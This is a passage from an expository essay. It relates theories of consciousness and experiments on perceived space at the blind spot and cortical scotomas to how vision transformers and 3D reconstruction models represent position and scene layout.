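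Haun and Tononi wouldn't expect decodable activity to be accompanied by experience, since they think a decoder reveals only what an outsider can read. They would instead have to explain how trying to form a mental image changes the brain's causal structure in people who succeed. A recent hypothesis is that imagery reshapes the spontaneous activity of neurons in early visual areas without making them fire. IIT could accommodate this because it gives inactive neurons a role, but fMRI can't measure the causes and effects the theory is based on.

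The failed decoding in people with aphantasia is weaker evidence against the view that space lies in similarities than it seems. It shows that the pattern for an imagined stripe doesn't resemble the pattern for a seen one. Second-order isomorphism requires only that the similarities among imagined things match those among seen things, and two or three kinds of stripe are too few to check this. The recalled positions in Favila's experiment are better suited to the test, but there were only four.

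Dennett and Pylyshyn can accept the memory results most easily, because those results show that people can have useful visual information without reporting an inner picture. Dennett still has to explain why most people believe they have images and a few believe they don't. Pylyshyn has more trouble with the differences between people. Someone with aphantasia presumably knows as well as anyone how long it takes to look across a map, or that the sun is brighter than a candle, and should be able to act on that knowledge. It's hard to see how knowledge they share would make one person's pupils contract more than another's.

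## Does experienced space follow the layout of visual cortex?

The experiments on filling-in and imagery measured activity on the maps in visual cortex without changing the maps. Researchers can also study whether space looks different to people in whom part of a map is missing or out of order. If the map helps to produce the experience of space, changing the map should distort that experience, but if it is only a source of information, the brain could correct for the change, as software corrects lens distortion.

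Everyone's V1 map is distorted, with far more tissue for a degree of visual angle at the centre of gaze than for a degree near the edge of view. Yet a coin doesn't look many times smaller when you look to one side of it, so the amount of cortex can't determine apparent size on its own. Someone who thinks the map matters could reply that the extra cortex adds more distinguishable places within the coin, or that the brain learns to correct its judgements of size. They could make similar replies about the blind spot.

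### Earlier measurements at the blind spot

People see no hole at the blind spot, possibly because the visual system joins the edges of the gap together. If so, two dots ten degrees apart, one on each side of the six-degree gap, should look only about four degrees apart.

Srimant Tripathy and colleagues tested this idea in 1995 and 1996 by asking people to judge lengths across the blind spot and the alignment of two dots on either side of it. Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) report in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* that the distortions were smaller than they would be if the blind spot's edges were joined, whether in the retina or in the cortex. Tripathy's group concluded that some mechanism compensates for the gap and leaves little or no distortion.

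This makes a drastic contraction very unlikely, but a small one would still interest supporters of IIT, because they expect the cortex at the blind spot to affect how much space people experience. Tripathy is now one of the researchers looking for a small contraction.

### What three theories predict

The new experiments belong to INTREPID, a project in which supporters of three theories of consciousness agreed on tests and recorded their predictions. Giulio Tononi represents IIT, Karl Friston represents active inference, and Cyriel Pennartz represents neurorepresentationalism. The theorists can't change their predictions once an experiment has started, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)* (2025).

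IIT holds that a change in how neurons can affect one another changes experience even if their activity stays the same. The part of V1 that corresponds to one eye's blind spot receives signals from only the other eye, so its connections may differ from those of the cortex around it. There is also less cortex for the blind spot. Abbatecola and colleagues say IIT can therefore be taken to predict that the blind spot will seem to contain less space.

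The other two theories are versions of *predictive processing*. In both, the brain maintains an internal model of what causes its sensory signals and revises the model when its predictions fail. In active inference, conscious perception also requires the brain to sample the world by moving the eyes or shifting attention. The internal model describes how the world projects to the eye, not how nerve fibres run to the cortex. A patch without receptors gives the model less information, so distance estimates should vary more but not be too small on average.

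Neurorepresentationalism attributes extendedness to the combination of several spatial frames, centred on the eye, the head and the outside world, using vision and signals about movement and balance. It doesn't require movement or attention. Much of this combination happens beyond V1, including in the parietal cortex. At the blind spot, the brain could estimate a distance from incomplete signals along the straight line through the gap and from signals along paths around it. Suppose the direct route made a ten-degree distance seem like four degrees and the routes around it gave the correct ten. If the direct route had a tenth of the weight, the combined estimate would be 9.4 degrees. If it had no weight, there would be no distortion.

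| Theory | Distance across the blind spot | Precision of judgements there | Distance across a region lost to brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Looks smaller | Lower | Looks smaller |
| Active inference | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Unchanged or slightly smaller | Unchanged or slightly lower | Unchanged or slightly smaller |

IIT and active inference both predict a loss of precision at the blind spot, so finding one wouldn't distinguish between them. IIT's supporters derived that prediction from general ideas about how people make perceptual decisions, not from IIT itself. The useful evidence is whether distances there look smaller on average.

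### Dots, circles and a curved path

Participants in the blind-spot experiments wear red and green glasses, which let the researchers show a stimulus to one eye while both eyes are open. The left eye's blind spot is on the left side of its view, at a place that the right eye sees normally. The researchers can therefore put one dot on each side of that place and show both dots to either the left eye or the right eye. They also test places above or below the blind spot, where both eyes can see.

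In the distance task, people see two pairs of dots and choose the pair whose dots are closer together. In the area task, they resize a circle at the centre of gaze until it looks as large as another circle, which either surrounds the blind spot or lies above it. In the motion task, a dot jumps through four positions beside the blind spot or above it, and people say which way its path curves. A straight path beside the blind spot should look bent if space contracts towards it.

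Each experiment requires 32 participants, more than most earlier blind-spot studies used, because any effect may be small. The stimuli stay clear of the blind spot's edge so that they don't trigger filling-in. An eye tracker stops a trial if the person looks more than two degrees from the fixation mark, since the blind spot moves with the eye.

When Abbatecola and colleagues wrote the protocol, they were still collecting data and expected results by the end of 2025. As of late 2026, neither they nor the other INTREPID teams appear to have published results on spatial experience.

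The results may be hard to interpret when they appear. IIT's supporters predicted that space would look smaller but didn't say by how much. The neurorepresentationalists defined a "modest" decrease as one with modest statistical significance, but significance depends partly on the number of people and trials, so this doesn't specify a size either. A contraction of 2 per cent could support both theories. No contraction would support both active inference and neurorepresentationalism. Tripathy's measurements suggest that these are the two most likely outcomes, so neurorepresentationalism is the least likely of the three theories to be contradicted.

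The consortium plans to use a Bayesian comparison, which rewards theories for narrow predictions that turn out to be right. For example, suppose one theory allows any contraction up to 2 per cent and another allows any up to 20 per cent, with all sizes in each range equally likely. If we ignore measurement error, an observed contraction of 1 per cent favours the first theory by ten to one, because the second spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide. But the theories specified only directions, so the researchers will have to choose the ranges, and their choice could determine which theory the comparison favours.

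### People who have lost part of visual cortex

The blind spot is a mild test, because the cortex for that region is intact and receives input from the other eye. A stroke can destroy part of V1, including its lateral connections, and leave a blind region, or scotoma, in both eyes' view. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes INTREPID's test of how space looks to people with such damage.

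Patients usually don't notice a cortical scotoma in the first hours and days, even if it covers half of their visual field. They learn about it later from difficulties in everyday life. According to IIT, the corresponding part of experienced space no longer exists, so patients have no blank area to notice. Dennett could say that no part of the brain registers that signals are missing. Only IIT's explanation implies that things on either side of the scotoma should look closer together, because part of the space between them has disappeared. A brain that doesn't register missing signals can still represent them as far apart.

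A few reports describe the effect that IIT predicts. In the "thin man" phenomenon, a figure that extends across a scotoma looks compressed. But Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier study that tried to assess how large the space across a cortical scotoma looks. It tested two patients with continuous vertical lines and used mostly qualitative methods. Patients might also see a figure as thin because they join its visible parts, without any general contraction of space. They are less likely to join separate dots.

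The researchers aim to test 24 patients at each of two sites, in Wisconsin and Boston, along with a similar number of people without scotomas. They map each patient's scotoma with a flickering checkerboard and choose three positions on either side of it. The patient then sees two pairs of dots, one spanning the scotoma and the other in an intact part of the visual field, and says which pair is further apart. Other tasks use three dots or, if the patient can see all the way around the scotoma, an outline that encloses it.

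The researchers vary the size of the comparison stimulus and fit the answers with the formula

ψ(δ) = γ + (1 − 2γ) / (1 + e^(−β(δ − δ₀)))

Here δ is the size of the comparison stimulus relative to its original size, and ψ is the chance that the patient will say it is the larger one. The slope β is lower when the patient's judgements are less precise, and γ is the rate of random mistakes. When δ equals δ₀, the chance is one half, so the two stimuli look equally large. If space isn't distorted, δ₀ should be 1. Contraction lowers δ₀. A value of 0.8, for example, would mean that a gap across the scotoma looks only as wide as a gap 80 per cent of its size elsewhere.

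Haun and colleagues calculate that 300 trials with a moderately sensitive observer would detect a contraction of 6.3 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. This looks too optimistic. The estimate of δ₀ has a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, so chance alone would produce an apparent contraction of more than 6.3 per cent about one time in twenty. If they use 6.3 per cent as the threshold for detection, they will miss a true contraction of that size about half the time, because half of the estimates will fall below the threshold. They would detect a contraction 95 per cent of the time only if it were about twice as large.

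This could affect which theory the results favour. The researchers plan to decide separately for each patient whether there is evidence of contraction, evidence of no change, or too little evidence to tell. Contraction in most patients would favour IIT, no change in most would favour active inference, and contraction in only some would favour neurorepresentationalism. But if space had contracted by 6 per cent in every patient, a test that misses many such cases might find contraction in only some of them, which would wrongly favour neurorepresentationalism.

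Even clear evidence of contraction wouldn't show that the missing lateral connections caused it. Damage to V1 also cuts off signals that later areas use to estimate distance, so an account based on function could explain the contraction too. Contraction would still count against active inference, whose supporters predicted none. When Haun and colleagues submitted the protocol, they had tested many of the patients but were still collecting data.

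### Overlapping and relocated maps

Some people are born with maps arranged differently. Normally, about half of the nerve fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain, so each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the scene from both eyes. In a few people these fibres don't cross, and each hemisphere receives both halves of the scene from the eye on its own side.

In 2012, Michael Hoffmann and colleagues reported brain scans of two such people. The maps of the left and right halves of the visual field lay on top of each other in V1, so the same patch of cortex responded to a place on the left and its mirror image on the right. If one of them looked at a point midway between the cup and the lamp, both objects could activate the same patch. The condition had no easily detectable effect on their perception or daily lives, although the cup and the lamp should appear in the same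 place if position on the cortex determined where things appear. The long-range connections into V1 and between the two hemispheres were laid out much as in other people, so Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that changes in local connections within the cortex had preserved normal vision.

This rules out the simplest version of the idea that experienced space follows the layout of the cortex. It doesn't rule out IIT, because the neurons for the left and right halves could be mixed together in one patch and still form two separate networks. Lehar's functional isomorphism allows the same arrangement. IIT seems to imply that many lateral connections between the two networks would make experienced space very strange. Someone who thinks a code is sufficient only has to assume that later brain areas can tell the two groups of neurons apart.

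In 2009, Lars Muckli and colleagues described a girl born without a right hemisphere. The left hemisphere normally maps only the right half of the visual field, but hers mapped both halves, and she had nearly normal vision in both. In her V1, islands within the map of the right half represented parts of the left half.

Neighbouring places in the scene may therefore be separated in her cortex. If her experience of space is as continuous as other people's, IIT can explain this only if connections join the islands in the right way. But good vision on both sides doesn't show that distances looked normal to her. INTREPID's distance task could test this by comparing pairs of dots within an island with pairs that cross its edge.

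### Stimulating the map directly

These brains had unusual maps from the start, so they had years to adapt. Electrical stimulation, by contrast, acts immediately. A small current in V1 can make someone see a *phosphene*, a spot of light, at the place the stimulated cortex represents. This can work even in people who have lost their sight, so activity on the map can make something appear in a particular place without any signal from the eyes.

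Michael Beauchamp and colleagues reported in 2020 that when they stimulated several points in V1 at once, the phosphenes (perceived spots of light) did not combine into a recognizable shape. If V1 worked like a screen, they should have formed a shape made of dots. When the researchers instead stimulated points one after another, as if drawing a letter on the cortex, both sighted and blind participants could recognize the letter. Blind participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute.

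The researchers used the cortical map to plan the drawings, so their success is good evidence that position on the map affects where people see things. The failure of simultaneous stimulation also shows that activity in the right places isn't always enough for someone to see a shape. But electrical stimulation activates many nearby neurons together, whatever they normally respond to, and currents from different electrodes can interfere with one another. The simultaneous stimulation may have failed because it produced unnatural activity, not because the brain can't use a spatial pattern. The sequence also gave people information about movement, so they may have recognized the letter from a series of directions, such as "down, then right", without forming a picture of the whole shape.

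### What a judgement of distance can show

Like the people with unusual maps, everyone has had a lifetime to adapt to their blind spots. Each eye movement can shift an object's image from one side of a blind spot to the other, and the other eye usually sees what is missing. This gives the brain plenty of evidence about the true distance across the gap, which it should use according to both predictive theories.

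IIT could explain a lack of distortion in two ways. The lateral connections might have changed during development so that experienced space is normal, or experienced space might still be contracted but people have learned to judge distances correctly. The second explanation would make the theory compatible with almost any result. It would also weaken the support IIT would get if the experiment did find contraction, because if people's judgements can differ from their experience, contracted judgements aren't reliable evidence of contracted experience.

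*Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes each theory's core claims from the auxiliary claims that its predictions may depend on. IIT's core claim is that an experience is a structure of causes and effects. To predict contraction at the blind spot, its supporters also have to assume that V1 contributes to that structure, that V1's lateral connections are different there, and that people's judgements reflect their experience. If the experiment finds no contraction, they could reject one of these assumptions and keep the core claim. If it finds contraction, the result would be stronger evidence that V1 affects perceived distance than that experience is a causal structure.

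The assumption about judgements is awkward for IIT because choosing the closer pair of dots is itself a function. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, discusses an article in which Seth, Block and Tononi separate consciousness from intelligence, which they define broadly enough to cover "performing functions" of any kind. Fleming objects that this definition counts every capacity cognitive science can measure as intelligence rather than consciousness. By the same definition, INTREPID's spatial tasks measure intelligence. Tononi can reply that people's judgements normally follow their experience, even if the two could separate in principle. That assumption is reasonable, but most of his opponents could accept it too, and the experiment doesn't test it.

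The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* reports on an analysis by Hakwan Lau and colleagues, who argue that many experiments on consciousness also change how well the brain processes a stimulus. The results may then reflect general processing rather than experience. This objection would apply to less precise judgements near the blind spot, since people could find the task harder without experiencing space differently. A consistent contraction would be harder to explain this way, because poorer processing alone should make judgements more variable, not consistently too small.

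Another INTREPID experiment avoids the problem of long adaptation by using light to silence groups of neurons in mice during a visual task. It tests whether inactive neurons contribute to consciousness, as IIT claims. But mice can't describe how anything looks, so the researchers have to infer even more about experience from behaviour.

The patient study is better for investigating adaptation because Haun and colleagues record how long ago each injury happened, although they didn't register a prediction about it. If space looked very contracted soon after a stroke and less so years later, the patients would probably have adapted. Researchers could then check whether the improvement extended to tasks the patients had not practised. For example, someone who has relearned how to reach across a scotoma has probably had little practice at judging whether a dot's path beside it is curved. If distances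 looked normal again but straight paths still looked bent, the patient might have learned to correct judgements of distance while the underlying distortion remained.

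## How vision networks keep track of location

Researchers can remove the location signals from an artificial network, leave everything else running and then put them back, which nobody can do with a person's visual cortex. The effect depends on how the network handles space. Convolutional networks, the dominant kind in computer vision during the 2010s, have a grid built into their connections. Vision transformers, which have since become standard, have no such grid and need another source of information about location.

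### How convolution preserves the layout

A convolutional network slides a small *filter* across the image. Suppose the filter has nine weights in a three-by-three block, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The network places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it, adds the products and writes the total in the top left cell of a new grid. It moves the filter one pixel to the right and fills in the next cell. The totals are large wherever the image gets brighter from left to right, so the new grid marks the left edge of a white cup on a dark table. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own grid for the next layer.

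Neighbouring cells in these grids stand for neighbouring places in the image, though the grids usually get coarser in later layers. If the cup moves to the right, so do the activations it causes, a property called *translation equivariance*. The connections define the layout, as they did for the scrambled squared paper after rewiring.

A convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere in an image, but the image's border can still provide information about position. To fit the filter over the outermost pixels, the network usually surrounds the image with a margin of zeros, which changes the filter's output near the border. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, cites a finding by Amirul Islam and colleagues that convolutional networks can learn a good deal about absolute position from this margin.

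### Patches as a set

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image typically becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a patch token, which is a list of 768 numbers in ViT-B, a common medium-sized version. It usually adds a *class token*, which belongs to no patch and which the network can use to classify the whole image. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, often twelve. In each block, *self-attention* moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately.

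For self-attention, the network calculates three lists from every token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update the cup's token, it multiplies the cup's query by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the new value for token *i* is

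*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

A block does this several times in parallel, in separate *heads* that each calculate their own queries, keys and values.

Suppose there are three tokens, for a cup, a lamp and a piece of bare table. The cup's attention weights on them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their values are 10, 4 and 0, so the cup's new value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 4. Swapping the lamp and table tokens changes the order of the three products but not their sum. Reordering the input tokens therefore only reorders the outputs, and the class token's output doesn't change. If the cup and the lamp each fit into one patch, a transformer without any positional signal will classify the picture the same way if they swap places.

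It also follows that two identical patches of bare table have identical tokens in every layer. The network has a separate token for each patch, but nothing distinguishes the two tokens.

### Adding a vector or rotating the scores

*Absolute* positional encoding adds a vector to each token before the first block. The network learns a different vector for each of the 196 positions. Each token then contains position information, which later blocks can keep, copy or discard.

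*Rotary* encoding doesn't add anything to the tokens. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. A ViT-B head has 32 such pairs, 16 for rows and 16 for columns. If a query's arrow starts at angle *a* and a key's at angle *b*, and the rotation is θ per column, a query in column *m* and a key in column *n* contribute

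|*q*| |*k*| cos(*a* − *b* + θ(*m* − *n*))

to the score. Only the offset *m* − *n* matters. For example, let both arrows have length 1, *a* − *b* be 40 degrees and θ be 10 degrees. With the cup in column 2 and the lamp in column 6, the cup's query and the lamp's key give cos 0° = 1. Moving both objects three columns to the right leaves this at 1, but swapping them gives cos 80°, or about 0.17. This pair of entries therefore favours whatever is four columns to the right. The values don't rotate, so position affects a token only through the weights that other tokens get, and the network applies the rotations again in every block.

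### Shuffling the patches

Mannes tested whether similarities between tokens follow the positional signal or just the picture. He ranked pairs of tokens by similarity and pairs of patches by closeness, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if closer patches always have more similar tokens, and about 0 if distance makes no difference. This is a test of second-order isomorphism, like the comparisons of neural responses in monkeys, but it uses only rank order.

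Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a high score doesn't prove that a network tracks position. Even untrained networks without positional encoding scored about 0.57 to 0.64. Mannes therefore shuffled the patches and left the positional signals in order, so that a patch from the bottom of the picture might get the signal for the top row. Any remaining spatial order had to come from the positional signals rather than the patches' content.

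In small networks trained without positional encoding, the score fell to nearly zero in every layer. With absolute or rotary encoding, much of the spatial order returned. Other networks had positional vectors, but Mannes reshuffled their patches throughout training. These networks also scored nearly zero, so the vectors organize the tokens only if each vector consistently goes with the same place.

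Networks with a consistent positional signal also lost less accuracy on damaged images. Under heavy JPEG compression, networks with absolute encoding lost about 43 per cent of their accuracy and rotary ones 30 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for networks without positional encoding. When Mannes halved the size of the absolute vectors, spatial order almost disappeared and the loss rose to 60 per cent. This fits his view that spatial order makes networks more robust. But the networks had not been trained with half-sized vectors, which could have reduced their accuracy for other reasons.

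### Position stored once

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, October 2026) compares absolute and rotary position encoding in nine networks that other groups had trained. Four of the networks use absolute encoding, four use rotary encoding and one uses both. All nine have twelve blocks and use a grid of 14 by 14 patches.

The same shuffling test showed where spatial order arises. With absolute encoding, spatial order was present from the start, and in the most closely studied network it reached 93 per cent of its peak after two blocks. With rotary encoding, it started near zero and took about four blocks to reach 68 to 100 per cent of its peak.

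They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each absolute network's activity after two blocks. In each autoencoder, 18 to 24 of the 3,840 features responded mainly to particular rows or columns. The main network had 20 such features, 18 of which each covered one or two adjacent rows or columns and together tiled the grid in order. A feature responded in the same band whether the picture showed cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano. Removing the row features reduced the share of variance in row position predictable from the activity from 0.99 to 0.51, but had almost no effect on columns.

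The table shows the effects of editing the positional signals in this network. "Spatial order" is the correlation between similarity and closeness. The probe predicted which of 196 positions a patch occupied, so chance accuracy is 0.5 per cent.

| Edit | Spatial order | Probe correct (%) | Images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 100.0 | 81.2 |
| Features replaced with those from the same place in another image | 0.76 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
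| Features set to zero | 0.25 | 67.2 | 61.5 |
| Features exchanged between places in the same image | 0.14 | 61.3 | 56.0 |
| Added vectors shuffled before the first block | 0.01 | 100.0 | 28.5 |
| Added vectors removed | 0.01 | 0.6 | 24.9 |

Replacing a network's features with those from the same place in another image doesn't lower accuracy, but swapping features between places in one image lowers it by about 25 percentage points. In one case, the swap changed the network's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug, although the pixels were the same.

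Shuffling the added vectors still leaves every place with its own vector, so a newly trained probe finds every position. But neighbouring places no longer have similar vectors, and the network can't use the new arrangement. A probe can therefore decode position perfectly even when the vectors have almost no spatial order and the network performs very poorly.

With the 20 features set to zero, the probe was still 67 per cent correct in this network and up to 93 per cent correct in the others, so the features don't contain all the information about position. They contain most of its grid-like organization. Other activity also carries position, in a form that a probe can decode but that doesn't make neighbouring tokens similar.

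### Position rebuilt in attention

The same method worked badly on the rotary networks. Reconstructing one network's activity with a sparse autoencoder changed the spatial order by as much as 0.21, even before any features were removed. The features that Mannes and colleagues found were also much less specific to rows or columns. Rotary networks may not have explicit row and column features, but this is hard to establish because the method worked so badly on them.

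The rotations are easier to control because researchers can turn them off exactly. Without any rotations, spatial order fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, and probes could no longer identify rows or columns. In the main rotary network, turning off only the row rotations cut the row probe's accuracy from 65.5 to 7.8 per cent, close to the chance level of 7.1 per cent. The column probe's accuracy stayed at about 63 per cent.

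Mannes and colleagues then turned off all rotations in the first six blocks and restored them in the rest. By the last block, the four rotary networks had regained 50 to 71 per cent of their normal spatial order, whereas the absolute networks never recovered after losing their positional features. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, since only the rotary networks received their positional signal again. Still, the recovery isn't trivial, because in training the later blocks had always received tokens that the earlier blocks had already organized.

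Some heads did much more of the rebuilding than others, and most of these mainly restored either rows or columns. Keeping one head's rotations off in the later blocks of the main network lowered row accuracy by 5.2 points but column accuracy by only 0.1. In the three rotary networks that classify images, the head that did the most rebuilding was also the most important for classification after the early loss. Without its rotations, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 7.6 points. In undamaged networks, removing the same head's rotations lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, so these results are better evidence about how the networks recover than about how they normally work.

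Rotations encode only the offsets between patches, yet probes can read a patch's absolute row and column from a rotary network. After four blocks, the probes were right 95 to 100 per cent of the time for patches at the image's edge, but only 14 to 56 per cent of the time for those at its centre. The network can apparently locate a patch at the edge because it has neighbours on only one side. Rotary transformers and convolutional networks thus both get absolute position from the border, but only convolutional networks need a margin of zeros to do so.

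The network with both encodings also shows that information a probe can read isn't always useful to the network. When the researchers turned off its rotations, the exact-position probe improved slightly, from 85.1 to 88.6 per cent, but classification accuracy fell from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. The added vectors produced most of the spatial order in the early blocks, and the rotations maintained it in the later ones.

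Only one absolute and one rotary network in the study shared a training recipe. Both classified about 84.6 per cent of images correctly, and they still showed the difference in where spatial order first appeared. The other contrasts are harder to attribute to the encoding alone.

### Separating content from position

The shuffling experiments show where position comes from but not how much attention depends on it. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses this by splitting each token into a baseline, a positional part and a content part. The baseline is the layer's average token over all images and places. The positional part is the average token at one place minus the baseline, and the content part is whatever remains. A probe couldn't find position in the content part.

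An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the same split into content and position shows how much each pairing, such as content with content or content with position, contributes to the score's strength. Most of that strength involved content in both a ViT-B trained with labels and DINOv2, which was trained without them. DINOv2 relied more than the ViT-B on combinations of content and position, and individual heads in both networks tended to specialize.

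This doesn't mean that attention mostly ignores space, because the content part includes everything that varies between images, such as whether a lamp is to the right of a cup. The positional part may also contain some typical content, because the top of a photograph is more likely than the bottom to show sky.

The positional parts also differed in shape. When plotted along their three main directions of variation, DINOv2's positional parts lay on a sheet in every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the network trained with labels, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer, although probes could still recover some information about position. A network can therefore lose most of a two-dimensional arrangement and keep a usable code for location. The plots could also miss directions with less variation that a probe can use.

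### Training without a positional signal

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, removed positional encoding altogether and gave the network an extra task during training. From each final patch token, a small attached network had to predict the patch's row and column, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. In a grid with 14 rows, the target for the fourth row is 3/13, or about 0.23. The training minimized

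total error = task error + λ × coordinate error

where λ sets the importance of the extra task. Liu and colleagues discarded the attached network after training, so the finished transformer received no positional signal.

On a set of 100 image categories, a ViT-B trained this way classified 72.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 68.1 per cent for rotary encoding, 66.0 for absolute encoding and 63.6 for a network with neither encoding nor the extra task. It also did better at labelling the regions of an image and estimating depth. When trained at one image size, it lost more accuracy than the rotary network on much smaller images, but training at three sizes largely fixed this.

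Adding the task of predicting each patch's coordinates doesn't change how self-attention is computed. If someone shuffled the patches, each would keep its predicted coordinates and the network would give the same classification. The network must therefore infer a patch's location from what the patch shows and from the other patches, much as someone solves a jigsaw puzzle. This works for most photographs, but two identical patches of bare table would get the same coordinates.

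The gain in accuracy may come from the extra task rather than from removing the encoding. Testing a rotary network that was also trained to predict coordinates could separate the two explanations, but the comparisons don't include one. Liu and colleagues also trained all their networks from scratch on fairly small datasets, so the advantage might disappear in large models.

### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

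Even with a good positional signal, a transformer can stop using a token to represent that token's location. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that some patch tokens had an unusually large *norm*, a measure of the overall size of a token's numbers. Most of these tokens covered uninformative background, such as a plain wall. They carried information about the whole image but had lost much of the information about their own patch, including its position. The network seemed to use them as working memory.

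Darcet and colleagues solved this by training the network with *registers*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. The registers took over the role of the unusual tokens, and the patch tokens became more useful for tasks that need local detail. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* confirmed that the unusual tokens also occur in smaller networks.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) then presented a solution that requires no retraining. In OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the researchers traced the large norms to fewer than ten units in one layer. By changing where these units were active, they could move the unusual tokens to any part of the image, or arrange them in the shape of a heart. Turning the units off reduced classification performance by about 20 per cent, so the network needs their activity.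 The researchers instead moved that activity to an added blank token.

A simple classifier using just one DINOv2 token identified an image's category 73.3 per cent of the time with a token from the centre of the image, and 84.5 per cent of the time with one of the unusual background tokens. It also reached 84.5 per cent with the added token, which suggests that this token had taken over the background tokens' role. DINOv2 with the added token labelled the regions of an image as well as a version trained with registers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applied a similar method to SigLIP2, an image encoder with a more severe version of the problem, and improved the pictures that a generator produced from SigLIP2's tokens.

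Registers may not solve the whole problem. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that background tokens resemble the class token from the start of training. It attributes this to a shortcut in which a network that only has to get the image's label right can spread information about the main object into the background. Limiting attention to nearby patches reduced the effect but slightly lowered classification accuracy.

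Trained registers may also do a somewhat different job from the tokens they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that registers were more closely associated with recognizable concepts, and the unusual patch tokens with structure and texture. Training with registers may therefore change how a network organizes information, whereas Jiang and colleagues' method mainly moves existing activity out of the patch tokens.

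### Where the maps and codes are

| Network | What makes two elements neighbours | Source of absolute position |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Fixed connections | The image's border |
| Transformer with absolute encoding | Similar positional vectors | The vector added to each token |
| Transformer with rotary encoding | Rotations that change attention scores | Mainly the image's border |
| Transformer without encoding | Only what the patches show | Only what the patches show |

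A convolutional network has an explicit spatial map because its connections keep neighbouring locations together. It also has a distributed code, since many filters jointly describe what is at each place.

A transformer with absolute encoding is closer to a list of coordinates, with an entry for every patch, even empty ones. The order of the entries doesn't matter, because each has its position written into it. The similarities between tokens recreate some of the grid's layout, and simple probes can recover the coordinates almost exactly, so the code also contains metric information about the image.

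Rotary encoding resembles the wires that made the scrambled grid work again. The operation that connects two tokens first supplies their spatial relation, and the tokens themselves become spatially organized only afterward. Rotary encoding works as a map, even though the tokens start with no location labels.

Lehar expects a separate value for every location. Transformers with unusual background tokens complicate this, because they have a separate token for every patch but use some of those tokens for something else. This fits Dennett's argument that a uniform surface doesn't need a separate record for every point, although it is evidence only about these networks, not about brains.

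All these representations describe positions in a flat image. A patch's row and column don't specify how far away the cup is or where it would appear from another camera position.

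## Can a model handle scenes without an explicit spatial layout?

When a camera moves sideways, a nearby cup shifts further across the picture than a distant lamp, so a system that predicts the new picture must account for depth. Some systems store positions in three-dimensional space. Others store lists of numbers that a network has learned to use, with no coordinates for anything in the scene. Comparing them tests whether a system needs an explicit layout to handle scenes, but it doesn't test whether any of these systems experiences a scene.

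### Blobs with coordinates

In *Gaussian splatting*, a scene is a list of soft blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw a view, a program works out where each blob falls in the picture and blends the blobs along each line of sight. A blob *x* centimetres to the right of the camera's axis and *z* centimetres in front of the camera appears *f* × *x*/*z* columns to the right of the middle of the picture, where *f* depends on the lens.

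Suppose *f* is 500 pixels. The cup is 20 centimetres to the left of the camera and 100 in front of it, and the lamp is 20 centimetres to the right and 200 in front. The cup appears at column −100 and the lamp at column 50. If the camera moves 70 centimetres to the left, the cup is 50 centimetres to its right and the lamp is 90, so they appear at columns 250 and 225. The cup is now to the right of the lamp in the picture, although neither has moved.

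A *point map* gives the 3D coordinates of the surface shown at each pixel. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes three transformers that take ordinary photographs as input. DUSt3R and VGGT predict point maps, while Depth Anything 3 predicts distances and lines of sight, from which a program can calculate the points.

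A list of blobs has no entries for the air between the cup and the lamp, so it is more like the coordinate list for the squared paper than an explicit spatial map, even though researchers call such representations explicit. A program can therefore draw a scene accurately from a new position without the filled-in block that Lehar describes.

### New views from learned tokens

Other systems also leave out the coordinates. *Less Decoder is More Encoder* (2026) describes a recent shift from fitting a 3D representation to each scene towards producing new views directly from learned tokens.

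1. A transformer turns the patches of one or more photographs into tokens, usually with information about where each camera was.
2. The system describes the requested view by giving six numbers for every pixel, which specify the line through space along which that pixel looks.
3. A second transformer groups these lines into small squares, and each square collects information from the photographs' tokens through attention.
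4. The network converts each square into a patch of the new picture.

During training, the system compares its picture with a real photograph from the requested position. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and *E* is the average squared error, then

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1/*E*)

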